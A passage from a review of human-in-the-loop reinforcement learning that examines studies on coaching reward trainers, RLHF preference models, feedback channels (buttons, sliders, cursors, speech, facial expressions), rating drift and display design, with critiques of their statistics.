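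The p-values for reward error are too small to have come from a sample of ten people. Sun and colleagues used a Wilcoxon test, which compares each before-and-after pair. If all ten people improve, the smallest two-sided p-value that an exact version of this test can give is 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002. The analysis probably treated each person's eight rewards as separate observations, because the resulting 80 pairs could produce p-values as small as those reported. But one person's rewards are not independent, because someone who has misunderstood the slider will get most of them wrong. The improvement may still be real, and if all ten people improved, it would be significant with the proper test. The p-values for the robot's movements are within the range possible for ten people.

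Sun and colleagues also compared each group only with its own earlier scores. They report no test of the difference between the groups, and a significant change in only one group does not establish that the groups differ.

The blue bar shows the correct reward, so this coaching is possible only on a practice task for which someone has already written the reward formula, and such a task doesn't need a human trainer. The method's value depends on whether the skill carries over to tasks without a formula. The line task was an easy test of this because it used the same arm, the same slider and almost the same formula, with distance from a line in place of distance from a point.

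Another ten people learned to demonstrate the correct movements instead of giving rewards. Robots that learned from demonstrations followed the ideal path more closely in short runs, up to 2.8 seconds for the point and 0.7 seconds for the line. In longer runs, up to 4 seconds, the robots that learned from rewards did better.

### Previewing what a reward will do

A coach can also let the trainer choose the reward and show how each choice would affect the learner. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, tested this with people training a simulated dog. They recruited 791 people online and analysed the results of 749.

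The dog lived on a row of four tiles, with the door to its home at the right-hand end. Trainers had 40 steps to teach it to head for the door from every tile. It started on the tile next to the door, so a trainer who rewarded it for going home would keep sending it back to that tile and would rarely get a chance to teach it anything on the other three. The efficient method is to drive the dog away from its home first, using the smallest rewards and punishments that will work, and then teach it the opposite, one tile at a time. Chuang and colleagues computed a near-optimal teacher, which needed 11 steps on average.

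Trainers gave feedback from −1 to 1 with a slider, or pressed a button to do nothing. A "brain scanner" above the tiles showed everyone how much the dog liked going left or right from each tile. For some trainers, this display changed as they dragged the slider, so they could see the effect of a reward before giving it. The others saw the effect only afterwards.

The preview made no significant difference to how many dogs people trained successfully (p = 0.42). Among the dogs that learned, it slightly reduced the number of steps. Chuang and colleagues used six versions of the dog, each with a different learning rule. The preview saved one to four steps with five of them and added about half a step with the sixth. Everyone could see the dog's preferences after each reward, so the experiment measured the value of the preview, not the value of seeing the preferences at all.

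The dog's learning rule mattered much more. Four versions replaced 90 per cent of their old estimate with each new piece of feedback and differed only in the discount factor. With γ = 0, people succeeded with 47 per cent of the dogs without the preview and 51 per cent with it. With γ = 0.9, they succeeded with 25 per cent without it and 22 per cent with it. Like the γ = 0 version, the other two versions ignored future reward, but one added up all its past feedback for a move and the other averaged it. People succeeded with 26 to 33 per cent of these.

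A learner that adds up its feedback is slow to respond when the trainer switches from punishing a move to rewarding it. If a trainer has punished a move three times at full strength, its score is −3, and it takes more than three full rewards to make the score positive. In the version with γ = 0 that overwrites old estimates, the score after the same three punishments is −0.999, and one full reward raises it to about 0.8.

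Chuang and colleagues proved that a perfect teacher who knew the learning rule could teach all these dogs equally fast, so they attributed the differences to the people. They concluded that people assume a predictable student that responds at once to the latest feedback, but they inferred this from which dogs people managed to train, not from asking people what they assumed. Alternatively, people may have succeeded with this kind of dog because it lets them recover quickly from mistakes, such as punishing too hard at first, whatever they assume about it.

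The success rates are also somewhat too low because Chuang and colleagues excluded the dogs that learned in fewer than 11 steps, about 9 per cent of them, reasoning that the trainer had been lucky. But the computed teacher averaged 11 steps, so the same rule would have excluded some of its runs.

### Coaching people to judge by a rule

The next study concerned comparisons instead of ratings. Many systems learn a reward function from people's choices between two short clips of behaviour, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The program has to assume a rule for how people choose, and it will misinterpret their choices if that rule is wrong. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to follow the assumed rule.

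The study mainly used two rules for how people choose between clips. Under partial return, people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, while under regret they prefer the one whose decisions are closer to the best possible. In the study's delivery game, a van loses a point for each move and earns 50 for reaching its destination, which starts five moves away in this example. In clip A, the van drives three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a one-point coin at the end, scoring −2. In clip B, it drives three moves towards the destination and scores −3. Partial return therefore favours A. Regret favours B, because the van's highest possible final total, including the clip, is 45 points after B but only 40 after A.

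Everyone learned the game's scoring first. The researchers then compared three interventions with control groups that did not get them:

- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each clip's score so far, or the points its route had thrown away. The researchers did not tell people to use these figures. The two groups that saw numbers had 39 and 43 people, and the control group had 42.
- **Training.** People learned to calculate one of the quantities, practised choosing by it with corrections, and heard how not to choose. Each group had ten people.
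- **Rewording the question.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", the screen asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making". Each group had nine people.

In a follow-up, new participants did the training and then judged clips from a different game, set in space, with different scores. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers had steered towards that rule.

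| Intervention | Choices matching partial return | Choices matching regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training, same game | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, new game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Rewording the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Showing the numbers worked for both rules, but like Sun and colleagues' blue bar, it requires a known reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offered it only as a proof of concept. Training worked for both rules in the same game, but only for partial return in the new game. People who had learned the regret rule found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at the calculation, and the researchers suspected fatigue. They also noted that the control group's choices already matched regret fairly well, which left less to gain.

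Rewording the question had a smaller effect, and only for partial return. In a further experiment, the researchers added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, and asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer people towards a third rule, based on expected outcomes. The question did not significantly shift choices towards that rule, but it did shift them towards regret, so the wording of a question can change answers in unintended ways.

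These results call for some caution. The significance tests count hundreds of choices per group, but in the training and question experiments each group had only nine or ten people, so the p-values have the same weakness as those for the robot rewards. Trained participants also answered a different question from the control group's, such as which path had the highest score so far, so the training effect includes an effect of wording. The researchers also removed many participants for failing checks of understanding or attention. In the first training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

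Following the rule did not always lead to better learning either. In the first training experiment, a program that assumed partial return learned poor reward functions from the people trained to follow that rule. The researchers traced this at least partly to the choice of clips. If all clips are equally long, adding the same amount to every reward does not change any comparison, so the data cannot determine the zero point. Determining it requires pairs in which one clip ends early, and the randomly generated clips included too few of them. When the researchers added 50 artificial choices of this type, performance improved.

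### Changing the algorithm or the trainer

Knox and Stone wanted designers to fit the algorithm to people, and warned against "naive hopes that the human will conform" to an algorithm's assumptions. They granted that instructions help and that trainers adapt to the agent they are training, but they worried that some appealing algorithms might not work with human reward even after instruction and practice.

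The dog experiment supports them, since it varied both the learner and the help that trainers received. Changing γ from 0.9 to 0 roughly doubled the success rate, while the preview left it about the same. A designer also has to change an algorithm only once, whereas every new trainer needs coaching. Chuang and colleagues add that it is unfair if a machine works well only for people who have learned how it works, because those with the least experience of technology lose out.

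Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue for changing how trainers give feedback. People will differ from one another and from even the best model of human judgement, and coaching can bring them closer to the model. A designer may also want a particular type of feedback because it allows a simpler algorithm, needs less data or comes with mathematical guarantees. Fitting the algorithm to people instead can mean using a myopic agent, which learns no goal.

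The two positions are closer than they sound. Knox and Stone both helped write the 2025 study, which trains people to conform and then measures whether they do, rather than relying on the naive hope the two researchers had warned against.

A more serious objection is that coaching may change what people express as well as how clearly they express it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their interventions change how a person turns their underlying reward function into a choice, without changing the function itself. That claim is reasonable in their experiments, because they had taught everyone the same scoring and could check the results against it. No such check is available when trainers have their own goals. If coaching led a trainer to choose a clip they thought worse, the program would record a preference the trainer did not have.

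Some participants evidently had such doubts. The researchers asked people in the training groups how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Agreement averaged 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret, yet training raised the share of choices that matched the rule by 22 percentage points for partial return and only 7 for regret. In the new game, the agreement scores were 4.8 for partial return and 6.6 for regret, and the share of matching choices rose by 26 points for partial return but did not change for regret. Coaching had more effect when people agreed with the rule less, as one would expect if they already followed the rule they found sensible. Sun and colleagues' novices likewise learned to give the lowest reward to a leap that hit the target, which few people would do without being told.

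The best reply to this objection is that uncoached feedback doesn't purely reflect what people want either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes going against their own judgement to teach it a norm. The wording "Which path do you prefer?" is also a choice, and people may interpret it in several ways. Some trainers, for instance, treat reward as a message to the agent rather than a score. If people are answering different questions, telling them which one to answer makes their feedback clearer.

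Which side is right depends on whose goal the agent should serve. A factory that wants an arm to move gently can reasonably teach its staff to penalise large movements, because the employer defines the correct reward and a coach can check trainers against it. When the agent is supposed to learn the trainer's own taste, as Cobot was, no one else knows the correct reward. A coach can still help such a trainer with the timing of presses or the meaning of the scale. But if the coach also tells them which behaviour deserves approval, the agent learns the coach's preferences instead of the trainer's.

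## Buttons, sliders, speech and faces as reward channels

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps in getting a trainer's judgement to the agent. The interface takes a measurement, such as a key press, a slider position or a camera image, and a program then translates it into something the agent can learn from. Even when the trainer judges a move correctly, errors can enter at either step, for example if the trainer hits the wrong key or the program misreads a smile.

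Metz and colleagues derived seven qualities of human feedback from a survey of 141 papers. Three of them are useful for ranking reward channels: cognitive ease (how little effort the channel takes), expressiveness (how much of a judgement the trainer can convey), and precision (how little noise the signal contains). The table entries are judgements based on how each channel works, not measurements.

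| Channel | What the program receives | Effort | Expressiveness | Where precision suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys or a remote | +1 or −1, and the time | Low | Two values | Wrong key, badly timed press |
| Repeated presses | Several values of +1 or −1 | Grows with strength | A few levels | Late presses count for the next move |
| Bar or slider | One number per judgement | Moderate | Many levels | Personal scales, drift |
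| Cursor position | A number at every step | Constant attention | Many levels | Drift, a cursor left at rest |
| Graded spoken words | A recognised word | Low, hands free | One level per word | Misheard words, talk meant for others |
| Thumb gestures | A label for a camera image | Low to moderate | Usually two values | Missed gestures, thumbs held up too long |
| Facial expressions | A predicted reward | None, unless posed | Possibly graded | Smiles about something else |

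### Keys and repeated presses

Two keys show clearly whether a trainer approves but are poor at showing how much. A trainer who finds a move slightly disappointing has to choose between a full −1 and nothing. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) adds that finding the right key can distract a trainer from watching the agent.

Repeated presses let a trainer give more levels of reward without new hardware, but they take time, and a fast agent may start its next move before the trainer has finished. In Knox and Stone's maze study, each step lasted 0.8 seconds and the program assumed that feedback lagged by 0.15 to 0.4 seconds. If every delay in that range is equally likely, and a delighted trainer presses the reward key 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 seconds after a move begins, the first two presses count wholly for that move. One fifth of the third press and all of the fourth count for the next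 one. The intended move gets a label of 2.8, and the next move, which the trainer has not yet judged, gets 1.2, more than it would get from a single deliberate press.

When setting the strength of feedback takes several movements, more of the feedback is credited to the wrong action as its strength increases. A device that sets the strength in one movement is safer for a fast agent.

### A kitchen robot and a second channel

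In Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which people taught a simulated robot to bake a cake, trainers gave rewards by drawing a bar with the mouse, and the length of the bar set the size of the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal used the game to examine earlier systems' assumption that the reward people give is compatible with the reward a standard algorithm expects.

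The algorithm treated each reward as feedback on what the robot had just done. People did use rewards that way, but they also used them to guide what the robot would do next. Suppose the robot has turned towards a shelf and the trainer wants it to pick up a bowl. The trainer might give a reward to encourage it to choose the bowl, but the algorithm would credit the reward to the turn. If the robot then picked up a spoon, the trainer would have rewarded a step towards the wrong object.

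A delay model like TAMER's cannot repair this, because it credits rewards only to actions that have already happened.

Based on the study, Thomaz and Breazeal gave trainers a guidance channel alongside the feedback channel, made the robot's behaviour reveal more about its learning, and had the robot respond to its errors. The guidance channel let trainers direct the robot's next choice without giving a reward. In *Teachable robots* (2008), they presented the work as a way to build learners around how people actually teach.

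In a second user study, the robot learned better when trainers had a guidance channel as well as a reward channel. The same researchers also tried a separate button for encouragement, and found that trainers who had it were less likely to use the reward channel to encourage the robot. About 200 people took part in follow-up studies with modified versions of the game.

The robot may have learned better because trainers with a separate channel for guidance gave cleaner rewards, or because the guidance itself told the robot which action to try. The guidance could have a large effect, since advice carries more information than a rating. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi add that people find advice less frustrating to give because it changes the agent's behaviour at once. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving some trainers a guidance channel that the robot secretly ignored. If that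 robot still learned better than one without the channel, cleaner rewards would be the reason.

People will use whatever channel they have for everything they want to express, and a program that receives only a number cannot distinguish a judgment of what it just did from a hint about what to do next. Adding a second button is a simple way to separate the two, provided that trainers know what each button is for.

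### Two levels or eleven

A bar or slider offers many levels of reward, but this only helps if people use them consistently. A choice among eleven numbers carries at most about 3.5 bits of information, compared with at most 1 bit for a choice between good and bad. But if a trainer would give the same move a 5 today and a 7 tomorrow, some of those bits are noise. Researchers have often preferred two levels for this reason, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that people usually give "nonoptimal numerical reward signals" when asked for a magnitude.

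In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of rating a robot with 90 online workers. Everyone watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to reach and press a button. Half of the workers rated each clip as good or bad, and the other half gave it a number from 0 to 10. The researchers did not tell the workers that the second hundred clips were identical to the first hundred. They had first shown the clips to three robotics experts, none of whom noticed the repetition.

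This design makes it possible to count how often people agreed with themselves. The last column of the table shows how often they would have agreed by chance if they had picked every answer equally often.

| Rating | Agreement with own earlier rating | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
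| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

Yu and colleagues concluded that people are less consistent with numbers than with good-or-bad ratings if an exact match is required, but about equally consistent if mismatches of up to two points are allowed. Although that tolerance covers up to five of the eleven values, random answers would pass the two-point test less often than the good-or-bad test, so the comparison does not obviously favour numbers. Real raters favour some values over others, which raises the rates of chance agreement by an unknown amount.

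The more practical objection is that small mismatches can affect the agent. Ratings of 4 and 6 agree within two points, but if the program subtracts 5 to create negative rewards, the 4 becomes a punishment and the 6 a reward.

Yu and colleagues also compared both kinds of rating with three quantities that different learning algorithms try to estimate from feedback. They found no significant difference in how well the two kinds matched any of the three. Choosing among eleven values evidently did not slow people down much. Sessions averaged 29 minutes 56 seconds with numbers and 29 minutes 22 seconds without, though time is only a rough measure of effort.

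The researchers then trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's ratings and tested it on the real robot, where total reward could range from −50 to 14. Agents that learned from the raw numbers, with 5 subtracted, scored on average about 0.9 points lower than agents that learned from good-or-bad ratings, so the extra rating levels did not improve performance.

The numbers became useful only after the researchers filtered them with a method they call STEADY. It sorts each person's ratings into a positive and a negative group:

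1. The program splits the first 20 ratings at their average.
2. It tries each new rating in both groups and keeps it in the one that leaves the two groups further apart.
3. It gives the rating more weight if it lies on the far side of its own group, away from the other one, and less if it lies between them.
4. If a rating could plausibly belong to either group, the program swaps the lowest positive rating and the highest negative one to reduce the overlap.

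A trainer who never rates below 5 can still give negative feedback, because their 5s and 6s fall into the lower group. Agents trained this way scored significantly higher than those trained on good-or-bad ratings (by 4.22 points) and those trained on raw numbers (by 5.12 points).

This is good evidence that a many-level scale can work better than a two-level one, at least on a simple task. It is weaker evidence about live training, because the workers rated recorded clips of one partly trained robot. They never saw it respond to their ratings, and they could take their time over each clip. People choosing a number while the robot keeps moving may be less careful.

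### Rating with the cursor

Zhang and colleagues designed an interface for agents that keep moving. The trainer holds the mouse cursor over a window and moves it to show how well the agent is doing. At every step, the program reads the cursor's position as a number from −1 to 1. The recorded data contain a rating about every half second, so ten minutes of training produces about 1,200 ratings.

A steady stream also simplifies credit assignment. The program shifts all the ratings back by a fixed delay instead of spreading a press over several earlier steps. The researchers chose the delays by trying the games themselves, settling on 2 seconds for a bowling game and 1 second for two maze games. The weakness is that every trainer gets the same delay. If a trainer takes 1.5 seconds to react in a maze game, the program will attach every rating to a moment half a second too late.

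The cursor also gives feedback at every step, even when the trainer looks away. If it is left at 0.7, the agent keeps receiving a reward of 0.7 until the trainer looks back, whereas a trainer who looks away from a keyboard gives no feedback. Constant feedback is an advantage only while the trainer is paying attention, although Zhang and colleagues regard it as an advantage because the agent never stops learning.

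Fifty adults with no previous experience of the algorithm or the games tested the method. In one maze game, the agent looked for treasure, and in the other it chased a fleeing opponent. Each person trained an agent for ten minutes, then a model of that person's ratings replaced them for another ten. Throughout, the agent received the human reward plus programmed rewards for succeeding.

In bowling, the method did only slightly better than the same learning algorithm without a trainer. In the maze games, agents trained by the 15 people who had scored best on a set of cognitive tests had success rates up to 30 per cent higher than the algorithm alone. Across all 50 trainers, the agents beat a version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points.

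The second comparison cannot show that a cursor is better than buttons. The Deep TAMER agents received positive or negative feedback at separate moments, but they also considered only immediate human reward and had no programmed reward for finding the treasure. The cursor-trained agents had the treasure reward and a discount factor of 0.99. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

Zhang and colleagues also show histograms of one person's feedback on the same task through both interfaces. The cursor ratings cover the whole range. The researchers take this as a sign that the ratings carry more information, but random hand movements would also cover the whole range.

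### When a trainer's scale drifts

Even an attentive trainer may rate the same behaviour differently as a session goes on. Yu and colleagues showed 90 people a hundred clips, then the same hundred again. Between the two sets, 74 people changed their average rating by more than 5 per cent of the scale, and 48 of those became more generous. After correction for multiple tests, the change was significant for 27 of the 45 people who gave numbers and 15 of the 45 who chose good or bad, so using two buttons reduces drift but does not remove it.

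The upward drift is interesting because the robot had not improved. With a learning agent, one would expect downward drift, as trainers come to demand more. Ji and Chen (2025) suggest in *Pref-GUIDE* that this happened in the cursor experiment. Random exploration of the maze might please a trainer in the second minute but annoy them in the eighth.

To check, they searched the ratings from all 50 trainers for separate moments when an agent had seen and done nearly the same thing. The ratings for these moments often differed widely. This shows that people were inconsistent, but not that their standards rose, since lapses of attention or a wrongly assumed delay would produce the same pattern. A direct test would examine whether later ratings of similar behaviour were systematically lower.

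Whatever its cause, inconsistency is a problem for a program that tries to predict the ratings themselves. Suppose a trainer rates exploring at 0.6 and standing still at 0.1 early on, and later rates them at −0.2 and −0.7. A model that averages the ratings would predict 0.2 for exploring, which matches neither of the trainer's ratings, even though the trainer rated exploring 0.5 higher than standing still both times.

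Ji and Chen therefore turned the ratings into comparisons. Their program takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and compares every pair, making 45 comparisons. The behaviour with the higher rating wins, unless the two ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, in which case the pair counts as a tie. The program then fits a reward model r in which the probability of preferring behaviour A to behaviour B is

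P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

If r(A) is 1 higher than r(B), the probability that the trainer prefers A to B is about 73 per cent. This probability depends only on the difference, so a trainer who becomes stricter about everything does not affect the model. However, the ratings no longer have a meaningful zero point.

Short windows also have drawbacks. If an agent behaves well for five seconds and badly for the next five, most of the comparisons within each window may be ties, although the trainer clearly preferred the first five seconds. The 45 comparisons also come from only ten ratings, so they are not independent. Even so, performance in these games fell when Ji and Chen compared ratings from the whole session instead of from short windows. It also fell when they removed the rule about ties.

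In the test, agents kept learning from the reward models after the trainers had finished, for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the maze games. With ratings from the 15 trainers who had scored best on the cognitive tests, comparisons beat direct prediction of the ratings in all three games. With ratings from all 50 trainers, comparisons did slightly worse than direct prediction in the treasure game.

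Ji and Chen then added voting. Each of the 50 trainers' models judged every pair of behaviours, and a new model learned from the averaged votes. Voting gave the best results with both groups of trainers. In the two maze games it beat a reward formula that experts had designed. Pooling everyone's data in one model worked better in bowling but worse in the mazes.

Voting suits tasks in which everyone wants the same result, such as finding treasure, and it needs many trainers. It would be the wrong method for an agent like Cobot, whose users wanted different things, because the average of their votes might please none of them.

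STEADY adapts well to personal scales, such as those of people who rarely go below 5, but it keeps its old ratings, so one new rating has little influence late in a session. The same study also tested a sliding window of the kind one might use against drift. It labelled a rating positive if it was above the average of the last 20 and negative otherwise, and agents trained this way scored 6.07 points lower than those trained with STEADY. This is probably because the average rises during a run of good moves, so the slightly less good ones fall below it and count as punishments. Ji and Chen's windows avoid this because they only rank the moves.

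A third approach is to help trainers score consistently. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes a screen that shows four earlier attempts with the scores the trainer gave them: the two whose predicted scores are closest to the new attempt's, and the two that followed the most similar paths. Trainers can revise the old scores or skip an attempt that is hard to judge. Agents learned a simulated button-pressing task from about 300 scores. Few people took part (the article gives the number as two in one place and four in another), and the comparisons were with a scripted teacher and with the task's true reward, so they do not isolate the effect of showing old scores. Trainers of a fast agent also don't have time to look back at earlier attempts.

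### Words and gestures

Speech lets people give graded feedback without looking at a device. In 2010, Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues published a method for training a robot by voice. In a simple system, a speech recogniser identifies a word and the program looks up its value, such as +1 for "good" and +2 for "excellent". Most people already know how these words rank, so the scale is easy to learn. The designer still has to choose the size of the gaps, and a trainer who says "excellent" about everything will teach the agent as little as one who always presses the same key.

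Spoken feedback is harder to time than a button press. The program can identify a word only once the trainer has said enough of it, and a long word takes longer than a short one. A designer who adds speech to a TAMER agent would need to measure these delays and adjust the credit window to match. Recognition errors can reverse a reward, for instance if the recogniser misses the "not" in "not good". People also talk to others in the room, so the program has to work out which words are meant for the agent.

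Thumb gestures require a camera instead of a microphone. Thumbs up and thumbs down convey about as much as two keys, but a person beside a robot needs no remote. The designer has to decide how to count a held gesture. If the program checks 20 images a second and counts each one, a thumb held up for two seconds counts as 40 rewards. If it registers a reward only when the thumb goes up, the trainer must lower the thumb before giving another, and a brief failure to detect the hand can turn one gesture into two.

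Some systems use signals that people do not intend as feedback. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* describes work by Ritschel and André, and by Weber and colleagues, in which an audience's laughter and smiles became rewards for a robot that told jokes. Laughter suits comedy as a reward because it is the goal, but in other tasks it may mean that the robot has done something ridiculous.

### Reading rewards from faces

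The main advantage of using facial expressions as rewards is that a person already watching the agent need not do anything extra. Earlier experiments with facial rewards were small or tightly controlled. In one, the person wore nine stickers on their face to help the program recognise expressions. In another, a single well-trained user taught a prosthesis controller which grip to select.

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* reports a much larger test at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. Visitors aged 6 to 72 trained a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario for up to 15 minutes while a camera recorded their faces. Of the 561 participants, 498 provided usable data. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Two groups heard that the agent would learn from happy and sad expressions as well as from key presses, and two heard only about the keys. Within each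 pair, one group could see a leaderboard with the scores of the friends or relatives training alongside them.

In fact, every agent learned only from the keys, because the researchers could not yet process faces accurately enough in real time. They later used the recordings to test whether a program could tell from a trainer's face which key the trainer had pressed.

They cut a clip from one second before each press to one second after it. They trained a neural network to classify the clips as positive or negative and tested it on people who were not in the training data. The last column is the approximate accuracy of always guessing the more common key, calculated from the proportions of positive and negative presses in each group.

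| Group | Correct | Always guessing the commoner key |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 66% | 50% |
| Told to use their face | 70% | 58% |
| Leaderboard | 73% | 52% |
| Told to use their face, with leaderboard | 78% | 58% |

Faces therefore revealed something about the trainer's judgement, though a program would misread between a fifth and a third of the presses. The researchers compared their results with random guesses, which were right about half the time in every group. The advantage in the last group falls from 27 points to 20 under the stricter comparison in the table.

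Accuracy was highest where people's faces moved most. Telling trainers to use facial expressions mainly increased movement around the mouth, while the leaderboard increased it across almost the whole face. But putting on a smile to teach an agent takes effort, much as pressing a key does. For spontaneous expressions, which would take no effort, the most relevant accuracy figure is 66 per cent, from people who had no leaderboard and no reason to perform for the camera.

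The test was also easier than live use would be. The program received only clips from moments when the trainer had pressed a key, so it did not have to distinguish feedback from other expressions. A live system would have to determine whether each smile was feedback, including smiles directed at a relative at the next table. It would also have to wait a second for the rest of each clip.

The researchers then simulated learning from faces alone. They replayed each training session and replaced the trainer's actual feedback with the predicted +1 or −1. In the first three groups, agents did only a little better than agents given random feedback. In the last group, they reached a game score of about 10, compared with about 20 for agents that received the correct sign every time.

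The replays also suggest that the level of a reward matters, not only its sign. Performance in all groups rose quickly and then fell, apparently because trainers had moved on from running to the right, which earns most of the points, to tricks such as collecting mushrooms, which earn none. Agents that learned from the full reward values recovered from this fall, while those that received only the correct signs did not. The full values included the strength of repeated presses and the division of credit between steps, so even a program that read the sign of every expression perfectly would lose useful information. The comparison is somewhat biased, however, because the replayed moves came from agents that had learned from the full values. An agent learning from signs alone would have made different moves and received different feedback.

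### Comparing one channel with another

A fair comparison of two channels would keep the task, the learning algorithm and the type of trainer the same. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) comes close. Its participants compared pairs of robot movements, either by choosing the better one or by using a slider to show how strongly they preferred it. The robot learned significantly better from the slider, although participants found the plain choice slightly easier and did not find the slider more expressive. Trainers' sense of how much they can express is apparently a poor guide to how much a program can learn from them. Participants made their comparisons at their own pace, so the result may not hold for live ratings.

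Most of the other figures come from different tasks and measure different things. The 78 per cent for posed faces is how often a program correctly guessed which key a museum visitor had pressed, while the 76 per cent for good-or-bad buttons is how often online workers repeated their own rating of a clip. The two figures therefore do not show that a face is as precise as a button. The cursor's results in the maze games are also not comparable with those of a slider on a robot arm.

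Ji and Chen's 2025 study does not answer the question either, because all its reward models learned from the same cursor ratings. Researchers could still answer part of it with little effort by reducing each recorded rating to its sign, training a new reward model on the signs, and leaving everything else unchanged. That would measure the value of the extra rating levels in live training. To measure the effect of the device itself, they would need to give some trainers a cursor and others two keys, and have the same algorithm learn from both.

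## What the trainer sees and how it changes the feedback

A trainer who misreads what the agent did teaches it the wrong thing, even if the button works perfectly. In the mountain car task, the car can roll left while its engine pushes right, so a trainer who judged only by its movement would rate an action the car had not taken. Knox and Stone's display therefore included a light blue bar whose position beside the car showed which way it was accelerating. In their maze, a robot that drives into a wall stays where it is, but its eyes point in the direction of its last action, so the trainer can still see what it tried. Wheel tracks show which cell it came from.

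The display is part of the reward interface because trainers rate what they believe the agent perceived and did, while the program attaches each rating to its own record of events. If a trainer's belief differs from that record, the recorded event gets the wrong label even when the trainer correctly judged what they thought had happened.

### A robot that lost track of an object

In a simulation, the program can draw its own record on the screen. A person training a physical robot watches the robot and the room instead, and the program's record can differ from both. Knox and colleagues had this problem with Nexi, the wheeled robot that learned from a two-button remote. Knox taught it five behaviours with the same learning program, changing only the feedback he gave and how he moved the object on the floor.

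| Behaviour | What the robot should do | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Face the object, roll up to it and stop just in front | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about 60 cm away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces away, never rolling forward | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
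| Magnetic control | Move as if an object behind it were pushing it away, otherwise stay still | 7.3 | 16.4 |

The whole session includes periods when Knox had switched learning off with a third button. Knox and colleagues traced nearly all the failed sessions to mismatches between what the trainer saw and what the program recorded.

The robot did not visibly start a new action as soon as the program chose it, because its wheels needed time to change speed. Suppose each action lasts 1.5 seconds and a turn becomes visible only after one second. If the trainer presses the button one second after the turn becomes visible, the program's assumed delays give half of the credit to the next action. Knox and colleagues set turns to last 2.5 seconds and other actions to last 1.5. In this example, the longer turn would get all of the credit. They also made the program repeat its previous action whenever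 its predictions were tied, so that the robot would change actions less often early in training and the trainer would have fewer changes to mistime.

With longer actions, the robot has fewer chances to correct its movement, and the trainer has fewer actions to rate. At its top turning speed, Nexi could turn about 21 degrees before it could choose another action. The shortest session, with 4.7 minutes of active training, had room for at most 188 actions.

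The other cause, and the most common one, was that the infrared cameras lost track of the object. When Knox moved it out of their range, the program kept using its last known position. If that position was straight ahead of the robot and Knox had since carried the object behind it, rolling forward would look like a mistake to him. His punishment would then teach the robot not to approach an object in front of it. Knox and colleagues added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras could not find the object. Sound works well for this because the trainer is watching the robot.

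After they added the alarm, Knox taught the remaining four behaviours in four consecutive sessions, each with much less active training time than "go to" had needed. These times cannot show how much the alarm helped, because Knox had also gained half a day of experience and adopted what he considered a better training strategy, and the behaviours differed in difficulty.

The evidence that Nexi learned comes from a single expert trainer and consists of videos and maps of its reward models, with no performance scores. The failures are more informative, because if an expert did not notice that his robot had lost track of the object, a newcomer is unlikely to notice without an alarm.

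Another solution is to show people only what the robot senses. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment in which Crick and colleagues did this with people who controlled a robot to demonstrate a task. These people performed the task worse than others who watched a video feed, but the robot learned more from their demonstrations. They could act only on information that the robot also had, so it could learn to connect their actions with its own sensor readings. The same reasoning should apply to ratings, although the experiment did not test them.

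### Confirming that a press arrived

Trainers also need to know which feedback the program has received. In the maze study, the screen flashed blue when a worker pressed the reward key and red when they pressed the punishment key. Without a signal like this, a trainer can't tell whether a press failed to register or the agent is slow to learn. They may press again to be sure, which doubles the label if the first press registered. A flash of the wrong colour also shows trainers immediately that they have mixed up the keys.

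A flash shows that a press registered and whether it was positive or negative, but not which action it will count for. A late press produces the same blue flash as one on time. The 2009 Tetris program gave trainers more information by displaying the total reward for the previous piece, but this also revealed the numerical values that Knox and Stone later chose to hide. A designer could avoid this by highlighting the move that received the credit without showing a number. Knox and Stone did not compare trainers with and without the flashes, so the argument for using flashes is based on reasoning about likely mistakes.

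### Showing uncertainty or performance

A display can also be designed to influence how much feedback people give and what they give it for. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues note in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* that trainers tend to give plenty of feedback early in training and very little later. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues tested two displays meant to keep trainers involved. In their online experiment, people trained a TAMER agent to play Tetris as often as they liked over seven days.

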